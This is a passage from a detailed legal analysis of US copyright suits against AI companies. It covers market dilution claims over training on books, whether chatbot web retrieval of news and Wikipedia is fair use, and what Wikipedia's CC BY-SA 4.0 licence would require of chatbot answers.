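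OpenAI replies that if the law does not recognise a harm, more of that harm does not change this. That fits *Google Books*, in which the Second Circuit disregarded lost sales to readers who had already found the fact they wanted. The authors' best answer is that the statute tells judges to consider the effect on a work's "potential market" and does not mention similarity. The precedents probably favour OpenAI. Chhabria himself acknowledged that dilution had never made a difference in a case before, so relying on it would be a considerable step for Stein. Sag thinks that individual authors' rights are a poor fit for a collective harm of this kind, though he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" might count in some circumstances.

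The authors also have a problem with causation. Their motion covers 194 books, a tiny part of what OpenAI used. Without those books, OpenAI's models would presumably write fiction about as well, and the authors would face the same competition. Their argument that a general model does not need their books makes this problem worse. They can reply that the court must consider what would happen if such copying became widespread, and that a model trained on no copyrighted books might write much duller novels, which is plausible but needs evidence.

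There is little evidence so far on either side. OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic fall in the sales trend for the authors' books after OpenAI launched its products. He then compared more than 100 of those books with books that OpenAI had not used in training, and found no significant difference. This comparison is a poor test of dilution because machine-written novels would compete with books in both groups and could reduce sales of both equally. The study of the overall trend is more useful, but it covers famous writers whose readers look for them by name. Chhabria expected newer and less well-known authors to be more vulnerable.

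In October 2026, Stein struck the plaintiffs' study of AI-written books, which leaves them with little evidence to counter these figures. The dispute was about the researcher's funding disclosures, so the study's findings may still be right, but Stein can no longer rely on them.

The plaintiff authors argue that they don't need such figures, because the defendants carry the burden of proof and a court can infer harm by logic. The Second Circuit did so in the *Internet Archive* case. But the Internet Archive was giving readers free copies of the same books, and it takes little evidence to infer that a publisher would lose sales that way. It is much less obvious that someone who buys a machine-written thriller would otherwise have bought one by David Baldacci.

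### How far the training position depends on the rest of the brief

The Foundation's position on training does not legally depend on its claims about retrieval and scraping. Alsup, Sag and the Department of Justice all reach the same result on training without condemning retrieval. As for scraping, Stein could excuse saving a page as one step in training.

The Foundation's position on retrieval makes its position on training easier to accept. A judge who worries that chatbots will replace articles, and who thinks the law can intervene only at training, may count the lost readers against training. The Foundation offers a separate rule for answers built from fetched pages, which could reassure that judge about newspapers and encyclopedias. The rule would not help with the novelists' dilution claim, because a model can write a thriller without fetching anything.

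The Foundation also has more at stake on retrieval because of what it concedes on training. If OpenAI owes no credit for training, Wikipedia's volunteers would depend on the retrieval rule for any credit in ChatGPT's answers. If Stein found both training and Browse to be fair use, CC BY-SA 4.0 would not bind OpenAI at either stage, except perhaps when a model reproduced a Wikipedia passage from memory.

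## Is fetching pages for an answer fair use?

According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation objects to web retrieval because the chatbot builds its answer from a source's wording and so comes between authors and their audiences. Existing law supports that argument fairly well when an answer closely follows one article, but poorly when the user only wants a fact.

Retrieval can infringe copyright at two points. The first is when OpenAI copies a page into the model's prompt, which requires fair use or a licence even though no user sees the copy. The second is when the model answers, but the answer can infringe only if it is substantially similar to the parts of the page that copyright protects. If ChatGPT reads a newspaper's arts listings and reports that a museum closes at five, the answer doesn't infringe, and the only question is whether OpenAI could lawfully copy the listings to find the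 closing time.

### What an answer is for

Under the first fair use factor, the publishers want to show that a chatbot's answer serves much the same purpose as their articles. Some of their best evidence is a statement by Microsoft's lead counsel, quoted in their motion, that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of providing links to look through, according to *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), by the legal news service MLex. Many people also read newspapers to get answers. Under *Warhol*, judges must compare the purposes of the specific uses, and an article and an answer that tell the same person about the same event on the same day have very similar purposes.

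OpenAI describes Browse as an interactive research tool, and its lawyers say this is nothing like reporting the news to engage readers. They rely on cases about companies that copied a protected work only to reach something unprotected inside it. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a software firm tried to stop a property data company from getting tax assessors' records out of its database program. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against the firm and said that even copying the protected arrangement of the records would be lawful if the records could not be separated from it.

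That case helps OpenAI defend the copy in the prompt, since software has to read an article to find the facts in it. It helps less on the question of purpose, because a newspaper's business is telling people what happened, and the software firm was not in the business of telling people what the records said.

OpenAI also cites *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the Second Circuit listed purposes that can justify copying, including providing a valuable service without letting the public see the copy. But the photographer who sued won, because the website that published her picture had no such justification. To rely on the decision, OpenAI must therefore show that Browse serves one of the listed purposes.

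### Facts and summaries

OpenAI's main argument is that nobody owns facts. Its lawyers give the example of an iPhone battery that lasts 24 hours and 31 minutes. A reviewer may have spent days and a good deal of money measuring that, but once a magazine prints the figure, anyone may repeat it. This is well-settled law, and it means a publisher can lose readers to a chatbot without having a copyright claim over the loss.

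Copyright protects how a journalist selects, arranges and words the facts. OpenAI cites *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999) for the rule that facts are free, but most of that Second Circuit decision favours the publishers. Comline sold English abstracts of articles from a Japanese business newspaper. The court held that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they closely followed the articles' structure and much of their content. It rejected fair use because the abstracts competed directly with the newspaper and Comline had added almost nothing. An abstract that shared only facts with its source did not infringe.

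Comline's abstracts were close to translations, and ChatGPT usually departs further from its sources. A summary that combines five reports on a hurricane probably resembles none of them enough to infringe. But if a user pastes in the address of one article and asks for a summary, the model has only its author's selection of facts to work from, and may also keep the order she put them in.

Two judges in the Manhattan court have disagreed, at least in emphasis, about chatbot summaries of news. In April 2025, Judge Stein found that the summaries before him were not substantially similar to the articles. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that OpenAI later tried to extend that ruling to books.

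In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon considered similar claims in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Cohere sells language models to businesses. It promotes its main product as a way to get the latest news and as a "knowledge assistant" that shortens research, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). The publishers allege that Cohere copied their articles, including some behind paywalls, and that its models give users whole articles or summaries detailed enough to replace them. McMahon refused to dismiss the claim over the summaries. She thought some examples in the complaint went well beyond reciting facts and borrowed the articles' expression.

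McMahon was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she did not rule on fair use. Her decision also doesn't bind Stein. Still, the two rulings are reasonably consistent if the outcome depends on how closely each summary follows its source. That would make it hard for either side to win a single ruling covering all of a chatbot's answers.

The Supreme Court's *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), which OpenAI cites for the rule about facts, also gives the publishers some help. The Court accepted that nobody owns the news but ruled for the Associated Press (AP), holding that a rival agency competed unfairly by taking AP's fresh reports and selling them as its own. Later courts have severely narrowed this protection for "hot news", and it was never part of copyright law. But the case does show that judges have long distinguished between repeating old facts and taking a competitor's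 news while it is still fresh.

### How much of the article reaches the reader

On the third factor, OpenAI's lawyers argue that Browse copies only what it needs to respond, because the excerpts are hidden and the number of borrowed words is limited. As an example of ordinary use, they reproduce an exchange from 26 September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. PPC Land describes it as a real conversation.

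The publishers have much worse examples, although they involve Copilot. In the *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the Daily News papers allege that on 22 March 2024, Copilot returned an entire *Chicago Tribune* article word for word, one day after the newspaper published it online. They say the response showed far more of the article than a Bing search result would and had no prominent link to the *Tribune*'s website. They also allege that Copilot reproduced nearly all of a *New York Daily News* article from 7 April 2024 about the Yankees' schedule during a solar eclipse.

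If those allegations are accurate, the two answers were almost certainly not fair use. Two examples don't show how often this happened, and Microsoft could have changed Copilot since. But the *Tribune* article was only a day old, which suggests the wording came from retrieval and not from the model's memory. A judge would therefore learn little about the risk of copying through retrieval from a count of memorised passages.

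OpenAI's word limit helps its fair use argument but still allows a thorough paraphrase. Suppose a 600-word article makes eight points, and ChatGPT covers all eight in 150 words of its own. The answer repeats no sentence, but it may leave the user with little reason to read the original. A judge would find almost no copying by counting words, but might find a good deal by comparing selection and structure.

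The publishers also point to custom chatbots that other people built on OpenAI's platform. PPC Land lists Bypass Paywall, Remove Paywall and Article Reader. Article Reader summarises a paywalled article when the user supplies its address. These tools show demand for replacing articles in this way, though OpenAI can say that somebody else designed them.

### Snippets, television clips and news alerts

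Three earlier cases concern services that copied large numbers of works and gave their users pieces of them. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit approved a search tool that showed three-line snippets. To limit what users could see, Google permanently withheld some pages of each book and showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and collections of short poems, where a few lines may be all a reader wants.

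The restriction on dictionaries is awkward for a chatbot that retrieves news, because many news items are short and a reader may need only the main point. It is also awkward for OpenAI when the source is an encyclopedia, because people often consult one for a single paragraph.

*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is probably the publishers' best precedent, and it binds Stein. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and turned the broadcasts into searchable text. Businesses and other organisations paid about $500 a month to search for a word, find every broadcast that mentioned it, and watch clips of up to ten minutes.

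Fox did not challenge TVEyes's search function on appeal, so the Second Circuit considered only the viewing function, which let clients watch the clips. It found this function somewhat transformative because it saved clients from monitoring hours of television. But the clips gave clients nearly everything they wanted from Fox's programmes, since most news segments last less than ten minutes. TVEyes also deprived Fox of licence fees, and its success proved that people would pay for such a service. The court held that the viewing function was not fair use. It also rejected the idea that, because news reports are factual, others may freely copy and distribute them.

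The Foundation's argument has a similar structure, since it would allow copying to build a tool but not everything the tool delivers. The Copyright Alliance cites *TVEyes* in the part of its brief that distinguishes *Google Books*. OpenAI's lawyers do not mention *TVEyes* in their September brief on news. Their natural reply is that TVEyes played Fox's own broadcasts, whereas ChatGPT writes its own sentences. This difference is important, and the publishers can overcome it only for answers that stay close to the original wording or structure.

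In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a monitoring service had scraped news websites and sent paying clients reports on topics they chose. For each article, a client usually received the headline, a link, the opening words and a short passage around the search term. These excerpts made up between 4.5 and 61 per cent of each article in the suit. Meltwater compared itself to a search engine, but Judge Denise Cote, of the same court as Stein, rejected the comparison because clients used the reports in place of the articles and clicked through only about 0.08 per cent of the time. She also noted that some of Meltwater's competitors paid the Associated Press for a licence. Stein does not have to follow her ruling, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

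Browse resembles each of these services in some respects:

| | *Google Books* | *TVEyes* | *Meltwater* | ChatGPT with Browse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user receives** | Three-line snippets | Clips of up to ten minutes | Headline, opening words and a short extract | New text based on hidden excerpts |
| **Original wording** | Yes, in fragments | Yes, in full | Yes, in part | Usually little |
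| **Could it replace the work?** | Rarely | Often | Often | Depends on the question |
| **Does it lead users to the work?** | Yes | Not its main purpose | Links, which clients rarely used | Links |
| **Existing market for licences** | Not for snippets | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some publishers |
| **Ruling** | Fair use | Not fair use | Not fair use | None yet |

An answer is more like the use in *Google Books* when it states one or two facts, draws on many sources and leads some users to read them. It is more like *TVEyes* when it delivers most of what a single article contains, particularly if the publisher already sells that kind of access. A daily briefing on a topic the user has chosen, with a few sentences on each story and links that hardly anyone follows, would be closest to *Meltwater*. ChatGPT can produce all of these, so Stein might reasonably decide that he cannot make a single ruling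 on Browse as a whole.

### Lost licence fees and other market harm

OpenAI's lawyers say that *Google Books* defeats the publishers' claim of market harm, because the Second Circuit refused to count sales lost to readers who only wanted a fact. On this view, a newspaper can't count the website visit it loses when someone learns from ChatGPT when a hurricane will make landfall. OpenAI is probably right about questions like this, which ask only for a fact.

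The publishers' claim for lost licence fees is stronger for retrieval than for training. Under *Bill Graham Archives*, a copyright owner cannot count those fees as market harm if the use is highly transformative. But in *TVEyes* the Second Circuit did count them, although it found the viewing function somewhat transformative. A judge who thinks Browse has a modest new purpose could do the same.

AI companies have already paid for this kind of use. In December 2023, OpenAI and the German publisher Axel Springer announced a deal for ChatGPT to give users summaries of the publisher's articles, with links. The Times' May 2025 agreement with Amazon covers training as well as summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant. Axios discloses a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI at the end of its report on the case. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New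 York Times’ lawsuit* describes partnerships with more than 20 publications, including some owned by News Corp and Condé Nast.

The New York Times adds in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that it negotiated with the defendants for months before suing. It says it has a history of allowing large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Apple, to use its content in new products. This supports the idea of a working market, though the failed talks also suggest that the parties were far apart on price or terms.

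OpenAI can reply that the fees in these agreements also cover the real-time and paywalled access that the Department of Justice mentions. If so, the fees are weaker evidence of what a copyright licence is worth. The Axel Springer deal included paywalled articles, which gives this reply some support.

OpenAI also cites the publishers' finances. The Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025 and expects to reach 15 million by the end of 2027, while Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025. PPC Land reports that the Times' digital advertising revenue rose by 20.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, but that in August Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell. These figures don't isolate the effect of retrieval, since the Times might have grown faster without chatbots and Ziff Davis's health sites might have declined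 anyway.

One argument that helps OpenAI defend training doesn't apply to Browse. OpenAI's lawyers call the training articles "old news" and doubt that anyone turns to ChatGPT for the contents of a 1970 newspaper. But OpenAI built Browse so that ChatGPT could answer questions about events after its training data ended. Retrieval therefore competes with newspapers' recent reporting, which readers are most willing to pay for.

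The Foundation has a weaker case than the newspapers on this factor because it has no sales or subscriptions to lose. Section 107 refers to the "value" of a work as well as its market, and the Foundation could argue that an open encyclopedia loses value when readers no longer see where the information came from. That reading is plausible, but the leading Second Circuit cases on market harm are about financial harm.

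### Publishers who did not opt out

OpenAI and Microsoft say that publishers could have kept their pages out of chatbot answers. Microsoft told Stein that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" and no evidence that anyone used its products as a substitute for their articles, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). Since September 2023, Microsoft has let websites use a tag that keeps a page out of its chatbot's answers but not out of Bing's ordinary results.

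Letting copyright owners opt out does not by itself make copying fair, because they normally don't have to tell people not to copy their work. But the opt-out may be relevant to market harm, since a publisher has a weaker complaint about a loss it can easily prevent. OpenAI's lawyers use the opt-out this way when they discuss what would happen if every company ran a service like Browse.

They also argue separately that the publishers gave an implied licence. OpenAI announced ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for users, in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Employees of the Times discussed the announcement nine days later, on 1 April. The newspaper waited nearly a year before blocking the program in robots.txt, and in April 2024 it set its servers to refuse the program's requests. The Intercept blocked it in January 2024. Other publishers acted sooner. A Reuters Institute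 study that OpenAI cites found that 48 per cent of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

The leading case for OpenAI is *Field v. Google* (2006), from a federal trial court in Nevada. Blake Field posted his writing online and sued Google for showing saved copies of the pages. He knew that a simple tag would have prevented this, and he left it out so that he could sue. The court held that he had given Google an implied licence.

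The Times, by contrast, says it objected to OpenAI's use of its work and spent months negotiating over payment. It sued in December 2023. If the Times took nearly a year to block ChatGPT-User, OpenAI is apparently claiming that the newspaper consented during some weeks when it was already suing. A judge could find that the Times should have edited the file sooner, but it is hard to see a plaintiff in that position as having agreed.

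*Meltwater* also weighs against OpenAI on robots.txt. Cote refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt restriction as permission, partly because she understood the file as a switch that either allowed or refused all crawling. OpenAI's lawyers reply that Meltwater offered no expert evidence about the file, and that OpenAI gives its programs separate names so that publishers can allow some uses and refuse others. This is a fair answer to that part of her reasoning, but OpenAI has since weakened it by revising its documentation to say that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

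Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only copies that OpenAI made before each publisher blocked the program.

### What the government has said about retrieval

In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office wrote that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is less likely to be transformative when its purpose is to produce summaries or shortened versions of the works it retrieves, such as news articles, as opposed to links. This is close to the Foundation's position, although the Office did not say that every answer based on retrieved text infringes.

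The report has limited authority. The Office released it as a prepublication version, and shortly afterwards the Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. Lowenstein Sandler (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that lets her stay while she challenges her removal, so the Office may yet publish a final version. The Department of Justice told Stein that Perlmutter's views on market dilution deserve no deference, but it did not address what her Office had said about retrieval.

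The department's statement addresses training but not retrieval. Its lawyers describe the output stage as a model responding from what it learned in training, and they do not mention a model that has just read a web page.

Each side could still use some of their reasoning. OpenAI can quote the department's view that an answer causes no relevant market harm unless it is substantially similar to a protected work, even if it competes with one. The publishers can quote its concession about outputs that reconstruct an original. The department also points out that in *Google Books* the Second Circuit assessed searching, snippets and the copies given to libraries separately, which is a precedent for the Foundation's approach.

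### The suits against Perplexity

Perplexity, a start-up whose product searches the web and writes answers with citations, relies on retrieval more heavily than ChatGPT does. Two News Corp subsidiaries, Dow Jones and the *New York Post*, sued it in 2024, and the Times followed in December 2025. One of the main complaints is that Perplexity offered to let people "skip the click". Steve Kramarsky, a technology lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*, regards this as the company's whole appeal. A company that advertises its answers as a way to avoid visiting sources will have trouble arguing that they help people find those sources.

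Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. Their case is the most similar to Wikipedia's situation because it concerns reference works that people consult briefly. According to the complaint, when a user asked Perplexity to define "plagiarize", it gave Merriam-Webster's definition word for word. A definition is short and factual, which limits its copyright protection, but copying it leaves the user with no reason to open the dictionary.

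These cases had probably not produced a ruling that retrieval is fair use by the time OpenAI filed its motion on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's lawyers cited a decision as recent as 26 August on another point, and would very likely have cited a favourable one on retrieval if it existed. Stein may therefore be among the first judges to decide the question.

### Do people click through to the publishers?

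Links matter legally because they give OpenAI its best reason to compare Browse to a search tool. A similar comparison failed in *Meltwater*, where clients rarely clicked the links.

The best public evidence on AI answers concerns Google, which places an AI-written summary above some of its search results. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center collected the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them, covering almost 69,000 Google searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits to results pages without an AI summary and 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 16 per cent of visits to pages without a summary and 26 per cent of visits to pages with one.

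That means about 150 clicks per 1,000 searches without a summary and at most 90 with one, a fall of about 40 per cent. But Google decides which searches get a summary, and it may choose simple questions that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by showing summaries to users chosen at random. PPC Land cites one that found a 39.8 per cent fall in clicks to publishers. The two studies measured slightly different things, so the close match may be partly luck, but together they make it very likely that summaries substantially reduce clicks.

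Google still lists ordinary results below its summary, while ChatGPT generally does not, so ChatGPT users probably click less often than these studies suggest. But many of them may have asked questions they would never have typed into a search engine, and in those cases no publisher lost a visit.

The publishers in the OpenAI case rely on another measure, the number of crawls per referral. They compare OpenAI's ratio of 1,500 with Google's, which Cloudflare's chief executive put at two in 2015 and 18 by June 2025. In Cloudflare's own figures for mid-2025, OpenAI's ratio was 1,091. A Cloudflare dashboard opened in July 2026 shows ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000 across companies.

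These ratios are a poor measure of retrieval because they can include crawling for training. Suppose OpenAI copies 1,500 pages and sends one visitor, but 1,400 of those copies are for training. The ratio for retrieval would then be 100 to 1. The figures also don't show how many people saw an answer and ignored its links. They do support the narrower claim that publishers get far less traffic per page copied than they once did from search engines.

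By contrast, OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found no effect from ChatGPT on their visits to publishers' sites. He didn't have enough data to include The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting in that study, so he looked at their overall traffic and found no effect there either. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but offered no analysis of their own to show that ChatGPT had reduced traffic.

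These findings can be consistent with the studies of Google. A reader might visit the Times 100 times a month, mostly through its app or home page, but twice after looking something up. If ChatGPT answers both questions instead, the Times loses all of that reader's visits that began with a question, but only 2 per cent of the reader's total visits. A study of total visits could easily miss a change that small. The loss could be much larger for a site like CNET, which depends more on people searching for product advice.

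Goldfarb also measured the effect of using ChatGPT in general. Much of that use has nothing to do with news, and some answers do not involve Browse. His study is good evidence that ChatGPT has not caused the Times a large overall loss of readers, but much weaker evidence about whether a person who asks for a summary of a particular article goes on to read it.

OpenAI and Microsoft are best placed to answer that question because each can count how often users click the links in its chatbot's answers. The public version of the publishers' brief leaves out Microsoft's click-through figures for Copilot, but Stein can see them. If they are close to Meltwater's 0.08 per cent, he will find it hard to accept that the links make Copilot a tool for finding news articles.

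## What would a chatbot have to do to obey a source's licence?

If web retrieval is not fair use, a chatbot that repeats Wikipedia's wording would have to credit and link to the article, name the licence and say whether it changed the text. It would also have to release any close paraphrase under the same licence. These requirements would not apply to an answer that states only facts. Most newspaper pages have no public licence, so the chatbot's operator would need the publisher's permission to repeat their wording and would usually have to pay for it.

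### When the licence applies

In a public licence, a copyright owner gives everyone permission in advance to use a work on stated conditions. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA 4.0, a public licence written by the nonprofit Creative Commons. Under section 2(a)(2), the licence does not apply where fair use or another exception does, so users need not comply with its terms in those cases. Section 8(a) adds that the licence puts no conditions on uses that would be lawful without permission.

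The ruling on Browse will therefore largely decide whether OpenAI's answers must comply with the licence. If Judge Stein rules against Browse, OpenAI will need permission for similar uses of Wikipedia, and the licence already offers that permission for free.

The licence lets anyone "reproduce and Share" the text, but only those who share it must give credit. Sharing means providing the text to the public in a way that requires the owner's permission. When OpenAI copies an article into a prompt, it reproduces the text without providing it to anyone. It could make that copy under the licence without crediting anybody, and its duties would begin when the chatbot answers the user.

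The same wording would cover private copies for training. Even if Stein ruled against OpenAI on training, a developer could still copy Wikipedia into a private dataset without owing credit. Wikipedia's volunteers therefore lose less from the Foundation's concession on training than it seems.

OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that an answer sent to one user does not reach "the public". The licence's definition includes material that members of the public can each get at a place and time they choose, which describes a chatbot fairly well.

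### Credit, links and notices of changes

Section 3(a) lists what someone who shares the text must provide:

- the creators' names, the copyright notice, the licence notice and the disclaimer of warranties, if the owner supplied them
- a link to the original, where that is reasonably practicable
- a statement that they changed the text, if they did, and any record of earlier changes
- a statement that the text is under CC BY-SA 4.0, with a copy of the licence or a link to it

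The licence allows any method of giving the required information that is reasonable for the medium, and its example is a link to a page that contains it. A Wikipedia article has a licence notice and a history page that lists its edits and who made them. Under the Foundation's terms of use, contributors also agree that a link to the article is enough to credit them, so a chatbot doesn't have to name the thousands of people who may have edited a popular article.

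One link to the Wikipedia article therefore meets most of the licence's requirements. The user can't learn from it that the chatbot reworded the passage, because Wikipedia has no record of that change. The answer would also need a short note such as "adapted from Wikipedia, CC BY-SA 4.0".

The operator must also avoid implying that Wikipedia's contributors endorse it. It may not add terms that restrict what users do with the licensed text. If its terms of service barred people from republishing answers, the operator would have to make an exception for Wikipedia's wording.

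### The same licence on adaptations

The share-alike condition in section 3(b) applies to people who share "Adapted Material", which is text based on the original and changed in a way that requires the owner's permission. They must release the adaptation under the same licence, a later version of it, or another licence that Creative Commons has approved as compatible. Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* notes that two of the organisation's six licences have this condition. One is CC BY-SA, and the other, CC BY-NC-SA, also forbids commercial use.

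OpenAI would give up little by meeting the share-alike condition. The licence on an adaptation covers only the adapter's own rights in what she added, and an operator may have no rights in text that its chatbot wrote. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author. OpenAI would have to label the adapted passage and let people reuse it, but it would not have to release its model or its software.

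### Three answers from one article

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the barn owl contained this invented paragraph:

A barn owl can catch a mouse in total darkness by hearing. Its face gathers sound. One ear sits higher than the other, so a rustle in the grass is louder on one side. The owl tilts its head until the two sides match, then drops feet first.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how barn owls hunt at night, and the software adds a paragraph from a source to the prompt. This example assumes that fair use does not cover the answer.

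| Type of answer | What the chatbot writes | What the operator owes |
|---|---|---|
| **Quotation** | The whole paragraph, in quotation marks | Credit, a link and the name of the licence |
| **Close paraphrase** | "Barn owls can hunt mice in complete darkness using only their ears. The face collects sound the way a bowl collects rainwater. Because one ear is higher, rustling grass sounds louder on one side. The owl tips its head until both sides are equal, then falls on the mouse with its feet out." | All of that, a note that the text has changed, and the same licence on the paraphrase |
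| **Facts only** | "Barn owls find prey mainly by sound. Their ears are at different heights, which helps them tell where a noise comes from." | Nothing |

Quoting the paragraph unchanged does not adapt it, so share-alike does not apply. The licence allows people to share the text "in whole or in part", so the operator can quote one paragraph without the rest of the article.

The paraphrase changes nearly every word but keeps the comparison with rain, the choice of details and their order. Copyright protects those choices, as the Second Circuit held in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, a case about abstracts of Japanese news articles. So the paraphrase is probably an adaptation.

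The third answer uses only facts, which nobody owns, so the operator needs no permission to give it. AI researchers have sometimes overlooked this. *Wikipedia's political bias*, a research column by Clayoquot and Bayer in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reports that an early version of a paper on a system called SILO said a journalist who cites information from Wikipedia must credit it. After Bayer questioned the claim, a later version referred instead to a journalist who quotes an article.

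Share-alike could apply to the whole answer in some cases. Suppose the user also asked where to see barn owls, and the chatbot added a paragraph about a nature reserve from other sources. If the Wikipedia paraphrase is in its own paragraph, the licence covers only that paragraph. If the model mixes the paraphrased sentences into the rest of the text, they are hard to separate, and share-alike would probably cover the whole answer. An operator could avoid this by quoting, keeping paraphrases separate, or stating only facts.

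Sticking to facts would be the easiest of these, but a chatbot that took only facts from Wikipedia would comply with the licence without crediting the volunteers who wrote it. That would be a problem for the Foundation. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* reports that it wants generative AI to credit the human contributions behind its outputs, so that readers keep visiting and some become volunteers.

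### What follows a breach

If an operator breaks the licence's conditions, its rights end automatically under section 6. It gets them back if it fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it, though the copyright owner can still sue over the earlier breach. An operator that never fixed the problem would also lose permission to copy the article into prompts.

A missing credit could be a breach of contract or copyright infringement, and the difference matters when the text is free. The main decision on this is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), from the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for controlling model trains. The software's licence required anyone who distributed a changed version to describe the changes and keep the copyright notices. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial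 product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of its changes.

The trial judge thought that Katzer had at most broken a contract. The appeals court held instead that the terms were conditions on the permission itself, so someone who ignored them was copying without permission. It relied partly on the words "provided that" in the licence. The wording of CC BY-SA 4.0 is at least as clear, because under section 3 the rights are "expressly made subject to the following conditions".

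Lawyers for both Jacobsen and Katzer accepted that damages for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate. Creative Commons' *THE "IP" Court Supports Enforceability of CC Licenses* (2008), published on the day of the ruling, pointed out that a claim for infringement lets the owner ask for a court order to stop the copying. The court also found that credit had economic value to Jacobsen because it led users back to his project, where they might join in. The Wikimedia Foundation, which was among the groups that filed a brief in Jacobsen's case, says something very similar about Wikipedia.

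*Jacobsen* does not bind Stein. The Federal Circuit applied the Ninth Circuit's law and sent the case back without deciding whether Jacobsen should get an injunction. At the time, the Ninth Circuit presumed that infringement caused irreparable harm. The Second Circuit dropped that presumption in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), so a Wikipedia volunteer seeking an injunction in New York would need evidence that the missing credit did harm that money could not repair.

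The Second Circuit's decision in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018) binds the judge in the OpenAI case. Great Minds, a nonprofit, published a mathematics curriculum under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. School districts, which could copy it for free, paid FedEx to print it, and Great Minds sued FedEx for infringement. Great Minds' lawyers included Rhett Millsaps, who later signed the Foundation's brief.

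FedEx won because the court, applying ordinary contract rules, found nothing in the licence that stopped a school from hiring someone to make its copies. An owner who wants such a limit has to write it into the licence. Creative Commons welcomed the result in *Recent U.S. Legal Decision Reinforces Strength of CC Licenses*. The result matched the arguments in a brief the court had declined to accept.

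OpenAI could use *Great Minds* to argue that it is only the copy shop and that the user is the one relying on the licence. On this view, a user who reads a paragraph in private shares it with nobody and owes no credit. The argument is reasonable when a user pastes in the address of a Wikipedia article and asks for a passage from it. It is weaker for an ordinary question, because ChatGPT's software chooses the source. The court in *Great Minds* noted that FedEx sold a copying service, not ready-made copies of the curriculum.

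### Who can enforce Wikipedia's licence

Clayoquot and Bayer point out that the volunteers who write Wikipedia, not the Foundation, hold the copyright in its text. In *Great Minds*, the Second Circuit repeated the rule that someone suing for infringement must own a valid copyright. The Foundation therefore could not sue OpenAI for copying an article without credit, even if it won the ruling it has asked for.

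A volunteer could sue, but only over her own writing. If 40 people wrote the barn owl article and three of them wrote the paragraph that the chatbot quoted, the other 37 probably have no claim over the quotation. Each of the three must have written enough for copyright to protect. American authors must also register their copyright before they sue, and few are likely to have done so for an encyclopedia edit. The cost of a lawsuit would discourage most of those who could still sue.

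The Foundation's proposal has a serious weakness. If a court ruled that retrieval needs a licence, newspapers could put pressure on OpenAI because they own their articles and have lawyers. For Wikipedia, much would depend on whether AI companies chose to comply.

The Foundation explained what it thinks compliance requires when a legal consultancy building a training dataset called KL3M asked about using Wikipedia. The Foundation said that many companies developing language models may not be complying, and that "a general notice to customers" would not be enough because everyone who receives the content must get the notice. The consultancy left Wikipedia out of the dataset.

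That reply was about training, but it makes more sense for retrieval. A line on a help page saying that some answers draw on Wikipedia would not tell a user which article the chatbot had quoted. The Foundation also says the licence's conditions are the same however a company gets the text. In a presentation, Wikimedia mentions scraping, bulk downloads and software interfaces. Paying for access through Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial service, would therefore not remove the duty to give credit.

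### Pages with no public licence

A newspaper that lets people read an article for free has not given anyone permission to copy it into a commercial product. If fair use does not apply, OpenAI needs the publisher's agreement, even if it links to or credits the article.

It would also need that agreement earlier in the process. If the paragraph about barn owls came from the Times, the answer that states only facts would contain nothing the newspaper owns. But OpenAI would have copied the article into a prompt to find those facts, and no public licence would cover that copy. C-Level reports that the Foundation wants chatbots to get rights holders' authorisation before reproducing their work, which Wikipedia's volunteers have already given.

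To obey a newspaper's licence, a chatbot's operator usually has to negotiate a contract. Sag's objection about the scale of the internet concerns licences for training. Licensing is more practical for retrieval because the operator can record which pages went into each prompt and pay only for those.

Some companies already pay in roughly this way. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 article by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, describes Perplexity's Comet Plus, which pays participating publishers when someone visits their content, an answer cites it, or an agent acts on it. Another service, Index by Parallel, uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors. A source's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the possible orders of adding the sources.

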